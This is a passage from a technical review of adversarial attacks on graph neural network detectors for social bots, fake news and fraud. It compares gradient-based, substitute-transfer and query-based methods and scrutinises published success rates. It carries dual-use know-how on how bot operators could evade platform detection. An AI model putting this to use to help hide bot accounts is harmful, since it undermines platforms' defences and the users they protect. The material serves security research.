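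The published method is less exact than this one-edge calculation. Wu and colleagues start from an adjacency matrix of all zeros to score deletions and from one of all ones to score additions, so other entries also change along the path. In an example with 20 steps, the scores were still close to those from removing each edge in turn. The better estimate requires a gradient calculation at every step, and they use more steps for nodes near the decision boundary.

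To measure how much the improvement matters for an attack, they attacked 100 random nodes with plain gradients and with integrated ones on three standard graphs (two citation networks, Cora-ML and Citeseer, and a network of political blogs, Polblogs). Plain gradients left 4% to 6% of the nodes correctly classified, and integrated gradients left 0% to 1%. Plain gradients estimated the effects of individual edges poorly, but the attack using them still succeeded on at least 94% of its targets.

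### Nettack: test every edge on a simpler model

Nettack, from Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, avoids estimating the effect of an edge from a slope. It computes the effect exactly, on a substitute simple enough to make this cheap. The substitute is a two-layer GCN without its nonlinear function, so its two weight matrices merge into one matrix $W$. With only two classes, the loss to maximise is

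$$\mathcal{L}_s=\left[\hat{A}^2XW\right]_{v,\text{human}}-\left[\hat{A}^2XW\right]_{v,\text{bot}}$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with self-connections, scaled by the number of connections of each account. A positive value means that the substitute labels the bot human.

The attack is greedy. It lists the permitted edges, computes what $\mathcal{L}_s$ would be after flipping each one (adding it if absent, deleting it if present), makes the best flip and repeats until the budget runs out. Flipping one edge changes only a few entries of $\hat{A}^2$, and Zügner and colleagues derive a formula that updates each entry in constant time. Nettack can also change node features, and it uses gradients only for those changes. The substitute is linear in the features, so these gradients are exact. A further test rejects edits that would noticeably change the graph's distribution of connections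 per node.

In the example with neighbours at 1.0 and 0.5, exact scoring would correctly choose the deletion. Greedy selection can still miss two edges that only work when changed together, because it scores each edge separately.

Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against the actual changes in loss and found that even the signs sometimes differed. They also attacked 40 nodes per run with Nettack and with a plain gradient method, then retrained a GCN on the altered graph. On Cora-ML, the GCN still classified 1% of the targets correctly after Nettack and 3% after the gradient attack. On Polblogs, the figures were 6% and 41%. Randomly adding edges to nodes of other classes, which requires knowing the labels, left 36% correct on Polblogs, so the gradient attack was less effective there than this random method.

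Despite that result, plain gradients can work well. Wu and colleagues' plain-gradient attack left only 4% of its Polblogs targets correctly classified, and Chen and colleagues report that FGA succeeded more often than Nettack while changing fewer links. The three papers differ in which gradient they use, how they choose targets and how they apply the edits. These choices seem to matter at least as much as whether the attack uses a gradient.

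Nettack doesn't need the final detector's parameters. Zügner and colleagues introduced the substitute to make the calculation tractable, and they train the model under attack only after altering the graph. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) describes the same approach for attackers who know the graph, features and labels but not the model's architecture or parameters. Mujkanovic and colleagues call Nettack "gradient-free", while papers on bots tend to list it with gradient attacks. A gradient-based attack therefore doesn't have to be white-box, and any of the four algorithms can run on a substitute.

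### PR-BCD: relaxed edges, one block at a time

Projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), from Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, delays the choice of edges until the end. It gives each potential flip a probability between 0 and 1 and adjusts many of these probabilities together. Projected gradient descent (PGD), an older attack, does this for every entry of the adjacency matrix. PR-BCD works on a random block of $b$ entries at a time:

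1. Draw $b$ entries of the matrix at random and set their flip probabilities to zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for these entries and move the probabilities in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the probabilities back to the budget, so that each lies between 0 and 1 and their sum is at most $B$.
4. Keep the promising entries and replace those at zero with new random ones. If more than half of the block is above zero, replace the lowest half.
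5. Repeat, then stop replacing entries and fine-tune the remaining ones.
6. Draw whole edges according to the final probabilities.

*Poisoning × Evasion* (2023), which builds on the method, specifies that the last step samples several sets of edges and keeps the one that works best.

For the projection, suppose the budget is one edge and three candidates have values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 after a gradient step. These add up to 1.8, which exceeds the budget. The projection subtracts the same amount, about 0.27, from each to get the closest permitted values, roughly 0.63, 0.33 and 0.03. The ranking stays the same, and the expected number of flips is now one.

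Fractional edges also introduce an error called the relaxation gap. Half a connection to the toy human gives a score of 0.70. A real connection is either absent or present, and the scores for those two cases, 0.80 and 0.625, average 0.71. The gap is small here, but Mujkanovic and colleagues consider it one of the biggest caveats of PGD on graphs.

When PR-BCD attacks many accounts with a shared budget, the choice of loss becomes important. The gradient for one edge contains the factor $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the detector assigns to the account being a bot. The size of this factor is 0.01 for a bot with $p = 0.99$, but 0.9 for a bot with $p = 0.1$, which the detector already misses. An attack that maximises the average loss therefore favours bots that are already misclassified. Geisler and colleagues found that such an attack on PubMed, a citation network, spent much of its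 budget on misclassified nodes. They replaced the loss with one that levels off for these nodes, so that the attack concentrates on nodes near the decision boundary. On common datasets, their new losses easily doubled the strength of the attack. The problem could be serious on TwiBot-22, where BotRGCN misses more than half of the bots before any attack.

### What a hidden detector takes away

Hiding a detector can deprive the attacker of several kinds of knowledge, and each missing kind leads to a different error. Throughout the table, the attacker expects following one human with a value of 0.1 to lower the toy bot's score from 0.80 to 0.625. The bot's existing neighbours count toward its score in every case.

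| Hidden from the attacker | What the detector might do | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Give the human a value of 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Architecture | Drop connections between very dissimilar accounts | 0.80 |
| Relation types and direction | Average over followers only | 0.80 |
| Feature processing | Include the human's posts and arrive at a value of 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Graph construction | Connect accounts by replies and ignore follows | 0.80 |

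If only the parameters are hidden, the attacker knows the formula for the gradient but not the weights $a$ and $W_{\text{out}}$. It can train its own copy, though two copies trained from different random starting values may rank the candidates differently. Mujkanovic and colleagues found an extreme case in ProGNN, a defended model that learns a cleaned-up graph during training. Their edits worked on a retrained model only if it used the same random seed. To fix this, they trained several models with different seeds and picked one at random for each gradient step.

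An attacker who doesn't know the architecture can't tell which formula to differentiate. The number of message-passing rounds determines which edges have any effect. In Simple-HGN and RGT, the weight of a new neighbour depends on its features, so the simple division by $d$ no longer applies. The detector may also contain a filter. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that Nettack wasted its budget against SVD-GCN, which replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version and so removes many of the added edges. If the toy detector dropped connections between accounts whose values differ by more than 0.6, following a human at 0.1 would not change the bot's score, but following an account at 0.35 would lower it to 0.69. An attacker who knew about the filter would choose the second account, although the plain gradient ranks it lower.

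A wrong assumption about edge direction can make the whole attack budget useless. Suppose the attacker's substitute averages over the accounts that the bot follows, while the detector averages over the bot's followers. After the bot follows three humans, the substitute's score falls from 0.80 to 0.45, but the detector's score stays at 0.80. The detector's gradient for each of those follows is zero, so thirty would work no better than three. More rounds of message passing would change the detector's score only if a chain of follows led from one of those humans back to the bot.

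FGA makes a milder version of this mistake. It averages the gradients for the two directions of a pair, so if the gradient is zero for the bot's follow and large for the human's follow-back, the pair gets half of the larger value. But the operator can create only the bot's follow, which has no effect. FGA, IGA and Nettack use undirected graphs in their original form, whereas PR-BCD can handle a directed matrix.

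An attacker can't tell from counts of missed bots whether it matters more that a bot follows humans or that humans follow it. In the TwiBot-22 counts by Mukherjee and colleagues, BotRGCN missed 75% of the bots that follow at least one human and 71% of the bots with a human follower. These rates are close, and many bots may belong to both groups.

Hidden feature processing affects the vector $x_u$ in the gradient, so an attacker with the right graph and the right type of model may still misjudge which accounts the detector scores as human. If the toy bot connects to accounts that the detector scores at 0.4, it needs ten edges to escape instead of three, and if they score 0.6, it can't escape.

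If the graph construction is hidden, the attacker doesn't know what the entries of $A$ represent, and following an account may not correspond to any entry, which leaves no gradient to compute for it. The construction may also use a threshold. If the detector connects two accounts once they have used three of the same hashtags, the first two shared hashtags change nothing, and a gradient computed at the start would miss the edge that the third creates.

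These errors matter only if they change which edits the attacker makes. For example, a substitute whose gradients are all twice as large as the detector's leads to the same FGA edits. A substitute whose architecture differs from the detector's may still be good enough if it recognises human-looking accounts and its edge gradients have the right direction. Transfer experiments test how often that happens.

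### Missing gradients, misleading gradients and memory

Yang and colleagues argue that gradient-guided attacks are impractical because bot operators can't compute the detector's loss gradients. An attacker with neither the parameters nor any feedback indeed can't compute them, but one with feedback has other options. In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) used gradient methods where gradients were available, genetic algorithms where the attacker saw the prediction confidence, and reinforcement learning where they saw only labels. An attacker who can query scores can also estimate the effect of an edge by comparing the scores before and after adding it.

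When the detector is hidden, an attacker can still compute gradients on a substitute model. Lan and Yuan describe gradient attacks as white-box when they differentiate through the detector and as transfer-based black-box attacks when they use a substitute. RoBCTRL already uses a substitute's predictions to reward its learning agents. If that substitute is an ordinary GNN, the same attacker could compute its gradients.

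The stronger objection is that a substitute's gradients may be misleading. Lan and Yuan mention that mismatched decision boundaries may limit transfer. But part of the error also occurs in white-box attacks. The toy forecast is 0.567 instead of 0.625 because it treats changing a whole edge as a tiny change. Integrated gradients and exact scoring reduce that error, but if the substitute has the wrong edge direction, even an exact calculation on it gives the wrong answer.

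Gradient attacks can also need a lot of memory, even when the attacker has white-box access. A dense gradient has one entry for every ordered pair of accounts. At four bytes per entry, one copy takes 34 megabytes for BotSim-24, 211 gigabytes for TwiBot-20 and 4 terabytes for the million users of TwiBot-22. The attack needs more than one copy. Geisler and colleagues put the requirement for PubMed, which has 19,717 nodes, at around 20 gigabytes, while a single copy would take about 1.6 gigabytes.

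PR-BCD largely removes this obstacle because the memory it adds to the detector's own grows with the block size rather than the square of the number of accounts. A block of one million entries takes about 4 megabytes per copy. It covers only 0.002% of the possible edges in TwiBot-20, but an attack can find good edges without examining every one. Geisler and colleagues found that PR-BCD performed about as well as the dense attack over a wide range of block sizes on small graphs, but that block size mattered more on larger ones. They attacked single nodes in graphs of up to 111 million nodes, and all nodes at once in graphs of up to 2.5 million.

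Mukherjee and colleagues claim that BOCLOAK uses up to 99.80% less GPU memory than FGA and PR-BCD. On BotSim-24, BOCLOAK used 11 megabytes, compared with 156 for Nettack and 286 each for FGA and PR-BCD, so the largest reduction was 96%. They attribute the difference to BOCLOAK not requiring GPU computation. Its advantage over FGA in ordinary memory was much smaller, at 1,450 megabytes against 1,720. None of these amounts would stop an attacker with a normal computer.

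A bot operator wouldn't need the dense matrix, because it can change only whom its own bot follows, which is one row of the matrix. For TwiBot-22, the gradients for that row would take about 4 megabytes.

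## Can a substitute model supply the missing gradients?

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an edit on a substitute model, for example with its gradients, and applies it to the hidden detector. The attack works only if an edit that causes the substitute to misclassify also causes a detector with a different architecture to do so. Edits often transfer in published experiments on bot, fake-news and fraud detectors, although the main result on bots is weaker than it appears from the headline numbers.

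### Why an attack can transfer

A query-free attacker trains the substitute on labelled accounts, for instance from a public dataset. Two models trained on similar accounts tend to learn similar patterns even if their architectures differ. If most accounts with a default picture and few followers are bots, both models will probably learn this pattern. Both also use the features of neighbours, so adding a neighbour that looks human should lower the account's bot score in both models.

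The two models don't have to agree closely. Suppose a new account with feature vector $x_h$ follows a bot that already has $k$ followers with average vector $\bar{x}$. In a linear version of BotRGCN with one round of message passing, the raw output $z$, which is higher for accounts that look more like bots, changes by

$$\Delta z=\frac{q^\top(x_h-\bar{x})}{k+1},\qquad q=W_{\text{in}}^\top a$$

where $W_{\text{in}}$ holds the weights for followers and $a$ those of the final layer. The vector $q$ is the direction in which a change to a follower's features raises the bot's score fastest. The attacker doesn't know $q$, only the substitute's version of it. If it moves the new account's features a distance $r$ away from $\bar{x}$, in the direction that lowers the substitute's score fastest, the detector's output changes by

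$$\Delta z=-\frac{r\,\|q\|\cos\theta}{k+1}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' directions. At 60 degrees, the attack keeps half the effect it would have with perfect knowledge, and it backfires only beyond 90 degrees. An imprecise attack can still work if the attacker has plenty of freedom to change features (a large $r$) and the bot has few followers (a small $k$).

The attacker also doesn't know when to stop adding connections. In the toy example, three human connections lower the bot's score from 0.80 to 0.45. A hidden detector that counts the bot's own value twice would give 0.51 after the same three connections, so the attacker would need a fourth. Without feedback, the attacker has to push the score well below the substitute's threshold to be safe, which uses up budget.

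### A generator for new nodes

The main transfer attack on bot detectors builds on G-NIA, which Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021) present in *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*. They allow the attacker to add one node and, for a single target, one edge. They first optimised each attack separately, using gradients to adjust the new node's features and edge until the attack stopped improving. This made a GCN misclassify 95% to 100% of nodes in a Reddit network, an Amazon co-purchasing network and the Citeseer citation network.

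Optimising every attack from scratch is slow, so G-NIA trains a neural network, the generator, to design the new node in a single pass, which is about 500 times faster. The generator scores the possible edges. During training, it chooses among them using a softened version of "pick the highest score" that gradients can pass through. After training, it picks the edge with the highest score.

Tao and colleagues then tested transfer by training the generator on a GCN and using it to attack a GAT and APPNP (a GNN that spreads information over more than two rounds). The attacked models mislabeled between 94.6% and 99.9% of nodes on the Reddit and Amazon graphs, so hiding the architecture provided almost no protection.

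Citeseer gave a very different result.

| Model under attack (Citeseer) | Errors without attack | Errors, generator trained with access to the model | Errors, generator trained on a GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 21.1% | 73.7% | 36.5% |
| APPNP | 19.9% | 41.5% | 28.9% |

The attack added 53 percentage points of errors with access to the GAT and 15 without it, losing about 70% of its effect. Citeseer's features record which words a paper contains, and the attacker can include only a limited number of them. The other two graphs have continuous features that the attacker can push to the extremes of the existing range. That fits the formula above, in which a large $r$ compensates for a poor angle. Bot detectors use both kinds of features, and a real bot operator has less control over them than G-NIA assumes.

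### Hiding a bot behind one new account

Wang and colleagues adapted G-NIA to bots in what they describe as the first study of node injection against bot detectors. Their attack has five steps:

1. The attacker trains the substitute. Four small networks encode the same four kinds of account data that BotRGCN uses. A relational graph convolutional network (R-GCN), the type of GNN used in BotRGCN, then combines the result with the neighbours' data.
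2. The generator takes the target bot's embedding (its vector inside the substitute), the average embedding of its neighbours, and the substitute's weights for the two classes. From these it produces an embedding for the new account.
3. A second network uses that embedding to choose whether the new account will follow the target or one of the target's direct neighbours.
4. The attacker adds the account to the graph, runs the substitute, and uses gradients to train both networks. The loss is the target's predicted probability of being a bot minus its probability of being human.
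5. The recovery module, which learns from the properties and embeddings of existing accounts, turns the embedding into account properties with blank text. Wang and colleagues then restrict the numerical properties to ranges they consider realistic.

The account that enters the graph after the fifth step is therefore only an approximation of the one the generator designed.

The experiments covered four detectors: a GCN, a heterogeneous graph transformer (HGT, whose attention depends on node and edge types), Simple-HGN and BotRGCN. The TwiBot-22 experiments used the paper's five subgraphs. "Success" means that the detector classifies the target as human after the attack. All values are percentages.

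| Detector | Cresci-15: success | Cresci-15: new account flagged | TwiBot-22: success | TwiBot-22: new account flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 95.7 | 0.0 | 94.0 | 2.7 |
| HGT | 94.8 | 0.1 | 89.4 | 5.4 |
| Simple-HGN | 95.7 | 0.0 | 74.9 | 7.4 |
| BotRGCN | 95.7 | 0.1 | 73.7 | 12.9 |

A similar architecture did not make transfer easier. BotRGCN resembles the substitute most closely, yet the attack had its lowest TwiBot-22 success rate there.

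The share of new accounts that the detector flags varies widely between runs. For HGT on TwiBot-22, the average over five runs is 5.4% with a standard deviation of 10.8. Five runs would give these figures if four had no flagged accounts and the fifth had 27%. The Simple-HGN figures fit the same pattern, with 37% in one run. So the new account usually escapes detection, but occasionally an attack trained in the same way produces hundreds or thousands of accounts that the detector flags. The loss in step 4 may explain this, because it covers only the target and does not penalize a new account for looking like a bot.

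### How many of those bots had already escaped?

Wang and colleagues don't require the detector to have caught a target before the attack, and they don't report how many bots it had missed. Their success rate therefore doesn't measure how often the attack made the detector miss a bot it had previously caught.

This hardly matters on Cresci-15, where the F1 scores that Feng and colleagues report for these four detectors imply a recall of at least 94%. If Wang and colleagues' versions performed as well, the attack made them misclassify at least 94% of the bots they had caught. But most bots in that dataset have few or no connections, and Wang and colleagues didn't test whether an ordinary human-looking follower would have worked as well.

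On TwiBot-22, the missing baseline changes the result. The calculation that put BotRGCN's recall at 48% or less gives upper limits on recall of 46% for the GCN, 34% for Simple-HGN and 29% for HGT. The table below uses these limits to estimate flip rates, assuming the attack didn't cause the detectors to catch any bots they had previously missed.

| Detector | Reported success | Bots missed before the attack | Estimated flip rate |
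|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 94% | at least 54% | at most 87% |
| HGT | 89% | at least 71% | at most 63% |
| Simple-HGN | 75% | at least 66% | at most 25% |
| BotRGCN | 74% | at least 52% | at most 45% |

These estimates are rough because the recall figures come from detectors trained on the whole dataset, while only about 9% of the accounts in the subgraphs are bots. Even so, the reported 74% for BotRGCN probably corresponds to a flip rate below 50%.

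The ablation tests, in which Wang and colleagues replaced parts of the attack with something simpler, support the same conclusion. They ran the first two tests only on TwiBot-22, and the values are success rates on that dataset, in percent.

| Version of the attack | GCN | HGT | Simple-HGN | BotRGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 94.0 | 89.4 | 74.9 | 73.7 |
| Edge to a random account near the target | 93.8 | 86.5 | 75.5 | 74.4 |
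| Target's own embedding instead of a designed one | 86.0 | 84.4 | 74.1 | 74.9 |
| GCN as the substitute | 80.2 | 84.1 | 76.9 | 74.6 |

Choosing the edge at random makes the attack at most three percentage points less successful, and slightly more successful against two detectors. Wang and colleagues suggest that their subgraphs leave out many of the target's neighbours, so the attack has few edges to choose from.

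The results for the copied embedding are harder to explain, because connecting a bot to a copy of itself shouldn't make it look more human. In the toy example, connecting the bot to another account with the same value of 0.9 raises its score from 0.80 to 0.825. Yet the detectors still classified 74% to 86% of targets as human with this version. The recovery step blanks the copy's text and restricts its properties, which may make the copy look more human. But the simplest explanation for most of these results is that the detectors were already misclassifying the bots before the attack.

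For Simple-HGN and BotRGCN, all four versions of the attack give success rates between 73.7% and 76.9%. Since changing the attack's design hardly changes these rates, the attack may have little effect on either detector. The results don't rule out that both detectors missed nearly three quarters of the bots before any accounts were added. Running them once on the unchanged graph would have shown whether they did.

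The design clearly does matter for the GCN detector. Success falls from 94% to 86% when the attacker copies the target, and to 80% when it uses a GCN as the substitute. Oddly, a GCN substitute does worse against this detector than an R-GCN substitute does, so sharing an architecture evidently wasn't what made the attack transfer.

The choice of substitute affected the new account much more than the target. With a GCN substitute, the detectors flagged the new account 67% to 80% of the time on TwiBot-22, compared with 3% to 13% with an R-GCN. Wang and colleagues think the GCN's weights contain less useful information because a GCN can't distinguish following from being followed. An operator who used a GCN would usually lose the new account, and might draw attention to the target too. The depth of the substitute also mattered. With three R-GCNs instead of one, the detectors flagged at most 0.4%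 of new accounts on TwiBot-22, but up to 14% on Cresci-15.

### When the detector's graph is hidden too

Wang and colleagues assume the attacker knows that the detector uses a follow graph. GAFSI, the fake-news attack by Zhu and colleagues, drops that assumption and uses substitute models for two different graphs. One substitute classifies a tree of posts descending from a news item. The other classifies news items in a bipartite graph, which connects each item to the users who shared it.

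The attack starts with a pool of accounts that the attacker controls. It uses gradients from the tree substitute to find user features that push the target item towards the wrong label, and keeps the accounts that have most of these features. It then picks those whose connection to the item has the largest gradient in the bipartite substitute. Each chosen account shares either the item or an existing post about it, whichever has the larger gradient in the tree substitute. Finally, the attack copies the existing post text that another substitute rates as most helpful.

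Zhu and colleagues attacked eight detectors that use four types of graph. They report error rates before the attack as a baseline. For comparison, they adapted SGA, the gradient attack from *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, and gave it only the bipartite graph. The table shows the percentage of fake items in the Gossipcop dataset that the detectors labelled real.

| Detector's graph | Detector | Before | SGA | GAFSI |
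|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users and news (bipartite) | GCN | 2 | 77 | 57 |
| | GraphSAGE | 10 | 37 | 92 |
| | GAT | 4 | 40 | 23 |
| News items with users in common | DECOR-GCN | 7 | 64 | 78 |
| Tree of posts | UPFD-GCN | 2 | 6 | 85 |
| | UPFD-SAGE | 2 | 21 | 68 |
| | UPFD-GAT | 2 | 20 | 75 |
| Tree in both directions | BiGCN | 4 | 8 | 63 |

SGA caused many errors in detectors that use the graph on which it computed its gradients, but far fewer in detectors that use trees. Guessing the wrong graph therefore weakened the attack more than guessing the wrong type of GNN. Part of the gap arose because Zhu and colleagues, when they extended SGA to trees, had its accounts share random posts about the item and left the new posts empty.

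GAFSI also started with some information about the hidden graphs. Its substitutes use the bipartite graph and the tree of posts, which six of the eight detectors also use, and BiGCN's graph is another tree. Only DECOR-GCN builds its graph in a clearly different way. The attack worked well against DECOR-GCN on fake news, but when the goal was to make real news look fake, it raised the error rate only from 4% to 24% on Gossipcop and from 10% to 37% on the smaller Politifact dataset.

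Its budget is also large. The attack can add as many new shares to each item as there were original sharers, which can double the item's audience. If an attacker could also double a bot's neighbourhood, even a rough idea of which accounts look human might be enough to evade detection.

Zhu and colleagues criticise Wang and colleagues for giving the new account empty text, which they expect to have little effect on a detector. They tested this in an ablation on detectors that classify posts by their text. On Politifact, BiGCN mislabelled 12% of items before the attack, 14% when the new posts were empty, and 91% when the attack chose the text. A bot detector also uses an account's numerical and categorical properties, so a new account without text still gives it some information. But an attacker can't use the substitute's gradients for text without a way to turn them into text.

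### What knowing the architecture is worth

Choi, Kim and Whang (2025) test this more directly in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*. Their attack, MonTi, hides a group of fraudulent nodes by injecting new nodes around it. A transformer processes the group, its neighbourhood and the new nodes together, then generates all the new features and edges at once. G-NIA must set the features before it chooses an edge, so it can't adjust them to each other in the same way.

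The attack experiments used three graphs: news articles (GossipCop-S), Yelp reviews (YelpChi) and insurance claims (LifeIns). The detectors are harder to attack than ordinary GNNs because their designers expected fraudsters to connect to honest users. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN learn which neighbours to use, and GAGA aggregates neighbours in groups. In one experiment the substitute was the same type of model as the detector, and in the other it was always a GCN. The values are the percentage of fraudulent targets that the detector labelled benign.

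| Dataset | Detector | No attack | Substitute of the same type | GCN substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop-S | CARE-GNN | 48.0 | 90.2 | 88.4 |
| | PC-GNN | 55.6 | 90.1 | 89.4 |
| | GAGA | 21.7 | 46.9 | 41.3 |
| YelpChi | CARE-GNN | 29.8 | 31.9 | 55.6 |
| | PC-GNN | 59.1 | 69.9 | 94.2 |
| | GAGA | 28.0 | 37.7 | 29.6 |
| LifeIns | CARE-GNN | 16.4 | 26.8 | 18.6 |
| | PC-GNN | 16.2 | 20.6 | 19.8 |
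| | GAGA | 15.7 | 35.0 | 27.3 |

Knowing the type of model helped in seven of the nine cases, usually by less than nine percentage points. In the other two, both on YelpChi, the GCN substitute did better by about 24 points. Averaged over all nine, the attack raised the error rate by 18 points with the matching substitute and 19 with the GCN. Perhaps the matching models have less useful gradients because they filter neighbours, while a plain GCN's gradients reflect more clearly how each new node would affect its neighbours.

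The GCN substitute still failed in some cases. It added less than two points against GAGA on YelpChi and only two to four against CARE-GNN and PC-GNN on LifeIns. A substitute with PC-GNN's own architecture did hardly any better against PC-GNN on LifeIns, so not knowing the architecture can't be the main obstacle there.

MonTi's strongest results depend on large groups. The number of new nodes grows with the size of the group and its neighbourhood, up to a cap. Choi and colleagues report separate results for the smallest groups in GossipCop-S, those with at most ten members and direct neighbours. The budget formula allows only one new node for these groups, a setting close to that of the bot attack by Wang and colleagues. With a GCN substitute, MonTi raised the error rate by 7 to 12 percentage points, compared with 0.1 to 1.4 for G-NIA, the method behind the bot attack. For groups with more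 than a thousand members and neighbours, MonTi raised it by 44 points against CARE-GNN and 27 against GAGA.

The comparison with bots is loose because the data and detectors differ, but it is another reason to doubt that a single new account hides most bots from a strong detector. MonTi also assumes one type of undirected edge, so a detector that distinguishes followers from followed accounts might be harder to attack.

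### Edge edits across architectures

The attacks described so far all add nodes. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent measurements for attacks that edit edges. It covers about 453,000 experiments on six standard graphs, none of them a bot dataset. Each attack used the same type of substitute model regardless of which model it attacked. The attacks targeted only nodes that the model had classified correctly, so the reported rates mean the same thing as flip rates.

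Nettack computes its edits on a simplified GCN, but a substantial part of their effect carried over to other architectures. With a budget of one edge, it flipped an average of 28% of targets across three citation networks and four types of GNN. Over budgets of one to five edges, it flipped 45% against GraphSAGE, the most resistant of the four, and 49% against GIN, another common GNN.

PR-BCD depended more on how well its substitute matched the target model. Its substitute is a GCN, and against GCNs it beat Nettack in 10 of 15 combinations of dataset and budget. Against the other three types of model, it did not outperform even FGA, a much simpler method. On a larger citation network with 169,343 nodes, PR-BCD used five edges to flip the predictions for 39% of targets in a GCN and 28% in GraphSAGE. SGA flipped more targets in GraphSAGE (71%) than in the GCN (59%), so a model other than a GCN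 isn't automatically safer.

Ngo and colleagues also tested a baseline that chooses edges from node degrees and features, without gradients or a substitute model. Against GCNs on the small citation networks, it flipped between 11% and 15% of targets with one edge, while the gradient attacks flipped between 23% and 36%. Against PNA, a GNN that combines several kinds of average and maximum, the baseline was the best method on two of the three networks.

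The results also varied sharply with the type of graph. In two graphs where connected nodes usually belong to different classes, a one-edge Nettack attack flipped a GCN's predictions for only 2% to 3% of targets, while FGA flipped 62%. Bots that follow many humans create this kind of neighbourhood, so an attacker who picks an attack for its record on citation networks could choose badly.

Another benchmark, *GraphIP-Bench* (2026), measures how often a substitute gives the same labels as the hidden model after training on that model's outputs. On PubMed, the agreement was 95% when the hidden model was a GCN, 92% for a GAT and 89% for GraphSAGE. On a graph of computer products, it was only 66% to 76%, with large differences between runs. Such a substitute has an advantage over a query-free one because its training data includes the hidden model's outputs. But agreement on existing nodes doesn't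 guarantee a successful attack, because two bot detectors could label every account in a dataset the same way and still respond differently to a new edge.

### Does hiding the architecture stop gradient attacks?

Gradient attacks can work against a hidden detector, contrary to Yang and colleagues' claim that they are useless. GAFSI and MonTi both rely on gradients, and both raised error rates by 30 points or more in many of their tests without access to the detector they attacked. Knowing the type of model helped MonTi little on average.

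Substitute models lose much of their value when the attacker can change only a few discrete features, as on Citeseer, or computes gradients on the wrong graph, as SGA did against the tree-based detectors. The evidence for transfer to bot detectors is weaker than the success rates of 74% to 94% on TwiBot-22 suggest, because the clear successes on bots come from the sparse Cresci-15 graph.

These experiments also give the attacker a major advantage, because Tao and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues and Ngo and colleagues each trained the substitute and the hidden model on the same split of the same dataset, varying only the architecture. Shared training data is one of the main reasons to expect attacks to transfer. A platform would train its detector on its own labels and probably on account data that outsiders never see. An operator who trained a substitute on TwiBot-22 could therefore face a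 much larger angle between the two models than any of these experiments measured.

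## How can an attack be built from the detector's answers alone?

An attacker who can query the detector can make a change, look at the answer and keep the change if it helps, all without a substitute model. The difficulty is the number of queries. TwiBot-22 has a million users, so testing every account that one bot could follow takes about a million queries, and choosing three follows one after another takes about three million.

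An attacker needs to test every account only to find the best follow at each step. Finding a good one takes far fewer tries. About 300 random tries give a 95% chance of finding an account among the best 1%, however large the graph is. A clever search method therefore has to beat random trial and error, which is much harder than beating exhaustive testing.

### What scores reveal and labels hide

On the toy detector, the bot's score falls from 0.80 to 0.625, 0.52 and then 0.45 as it connects to three human accounts. An attacker who sees the scores can measure progress from the first connection, while the label doesn't change until the third. The attacker can also use scores to rank candidate accounts. The label stays "bot" whether the bot first connects to an account with a value of 0.1 or one with a value of 0.5, but the score drops to 0.625 with the former and only to 0.725 with the latter.

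A label becomes informative when the bot's score is close to the threshold. Once the bot has two human connections and a score of 0.52, adding the account at 0.1 changes the verdict to "human", but adding the one at 0.5 doesn't. An attacker who sees only labels can therefore look for the decision boundary first and compare candidate accounts there.

Querying the real detector also lets the attacker catch errors that would go unnoticed with a substitute model. For example, an attacker who is wrong about which edge direction matters needs only one or two score queries to see that new follows have no effect.

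### Estimating gradients from scores

The simplest way to estimate a gradient the attacker can't see is to change one input slightly and measure the effect on the score. Suppose the attacker connects the toy bot to a helper account and can adjust the helper's suspicion value. The bot's score is 0.725 with the helper at 0.5 and 0.75 with the helper at 0.6, so the slope is 0.025 / 0.1, or 0.25. Because the slope is positive, the attacker can tell that lowering the helper's value will lower the bot's score, even without knowing the detector's formula.

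An account with $D$ features needs $D+1$ such queries for a complete gradient. Natural evolution strategies (NES) use random directions instead:

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Z_i\,\mathcal{L}(x+\sigma Z_i)$$

Here $x$ contains the helper's features, each $Z_i$ is a random direction, $\sigma$ is the step size, and each of the $n$ terms requires one query. Directions that led to a high loss get more weight in the sum. A smaller $n$ uses fewer queries but makes the estimate noisier.

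Wang, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Cluster Attack*, use this estimate to misclassify several target nodes with a few shared helpers. (These are not the Wang and colleagues who attacked bot detectors.) Each target gets one new edge, and the attacker sees only the targets and their direct neighbours. The attack has four steps:

1. Attach a trial node to each target and use score queries to find the features that do the most damage. The resulting feature vector is the target's "adversarial vulnerability".
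2. Group targets with similar vulnerabilities, using k-means clustering.
3. Inject one node per group, with the group's average vector as its features, and connect it to every target in the group.
4. Refine the features of each injected node with further queries.

Grouping the targets determines which edges to add, so the attack doesn't have to search through possible edges. If the features are discrete, such as the presence of a word, the attack flips one feature at a time instead of using NES. After each flip, it queries the detector for the score and keeps the flip if the loss improves.

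The query budget is $K = T K_t + N K_f$ for $T$ targets and $N$ injected nodes, where $K_t$ is the number of queries per target in step 1 and $K_f$ the number per injected node in step 4. On the Cora citation network, both equal the number of features, 1,433. Ten targets and four injected nodes therefore require 20,062 queries, or about 2,000 per target. Across all the main experiments, the attack uses between roughly 1,700 and 8,600 queries per target.

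When there were three targets, each could have its own helper, and the attack succeeded on 99% of targets in Cora and 100% in Citeseer. When ten targets shared four helpers, success fell to 72% in Cora and 70% in Citeseer. Wang, Hao and colleagues found that the attack still worked well with 40% of the queries, or about 800 per target for ten targets on Cora.

The results on larger graphs varied much more. With 12 targets, the attack succeeded on 67% of them in ogbn-arxiv, a citation network, but on only 15% in a graph of Reddit posts. The Reddit graph has about 50 edges per node, compared with about 7 in ogbn-arxiv, and a new neighbour has less influence on a well-connected node. The average bot in TwiBot-22 has 3.6 connections, so attacking it would probably be more like attacking a node in ogbn-arxiv.

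### Finding the boundary with labels

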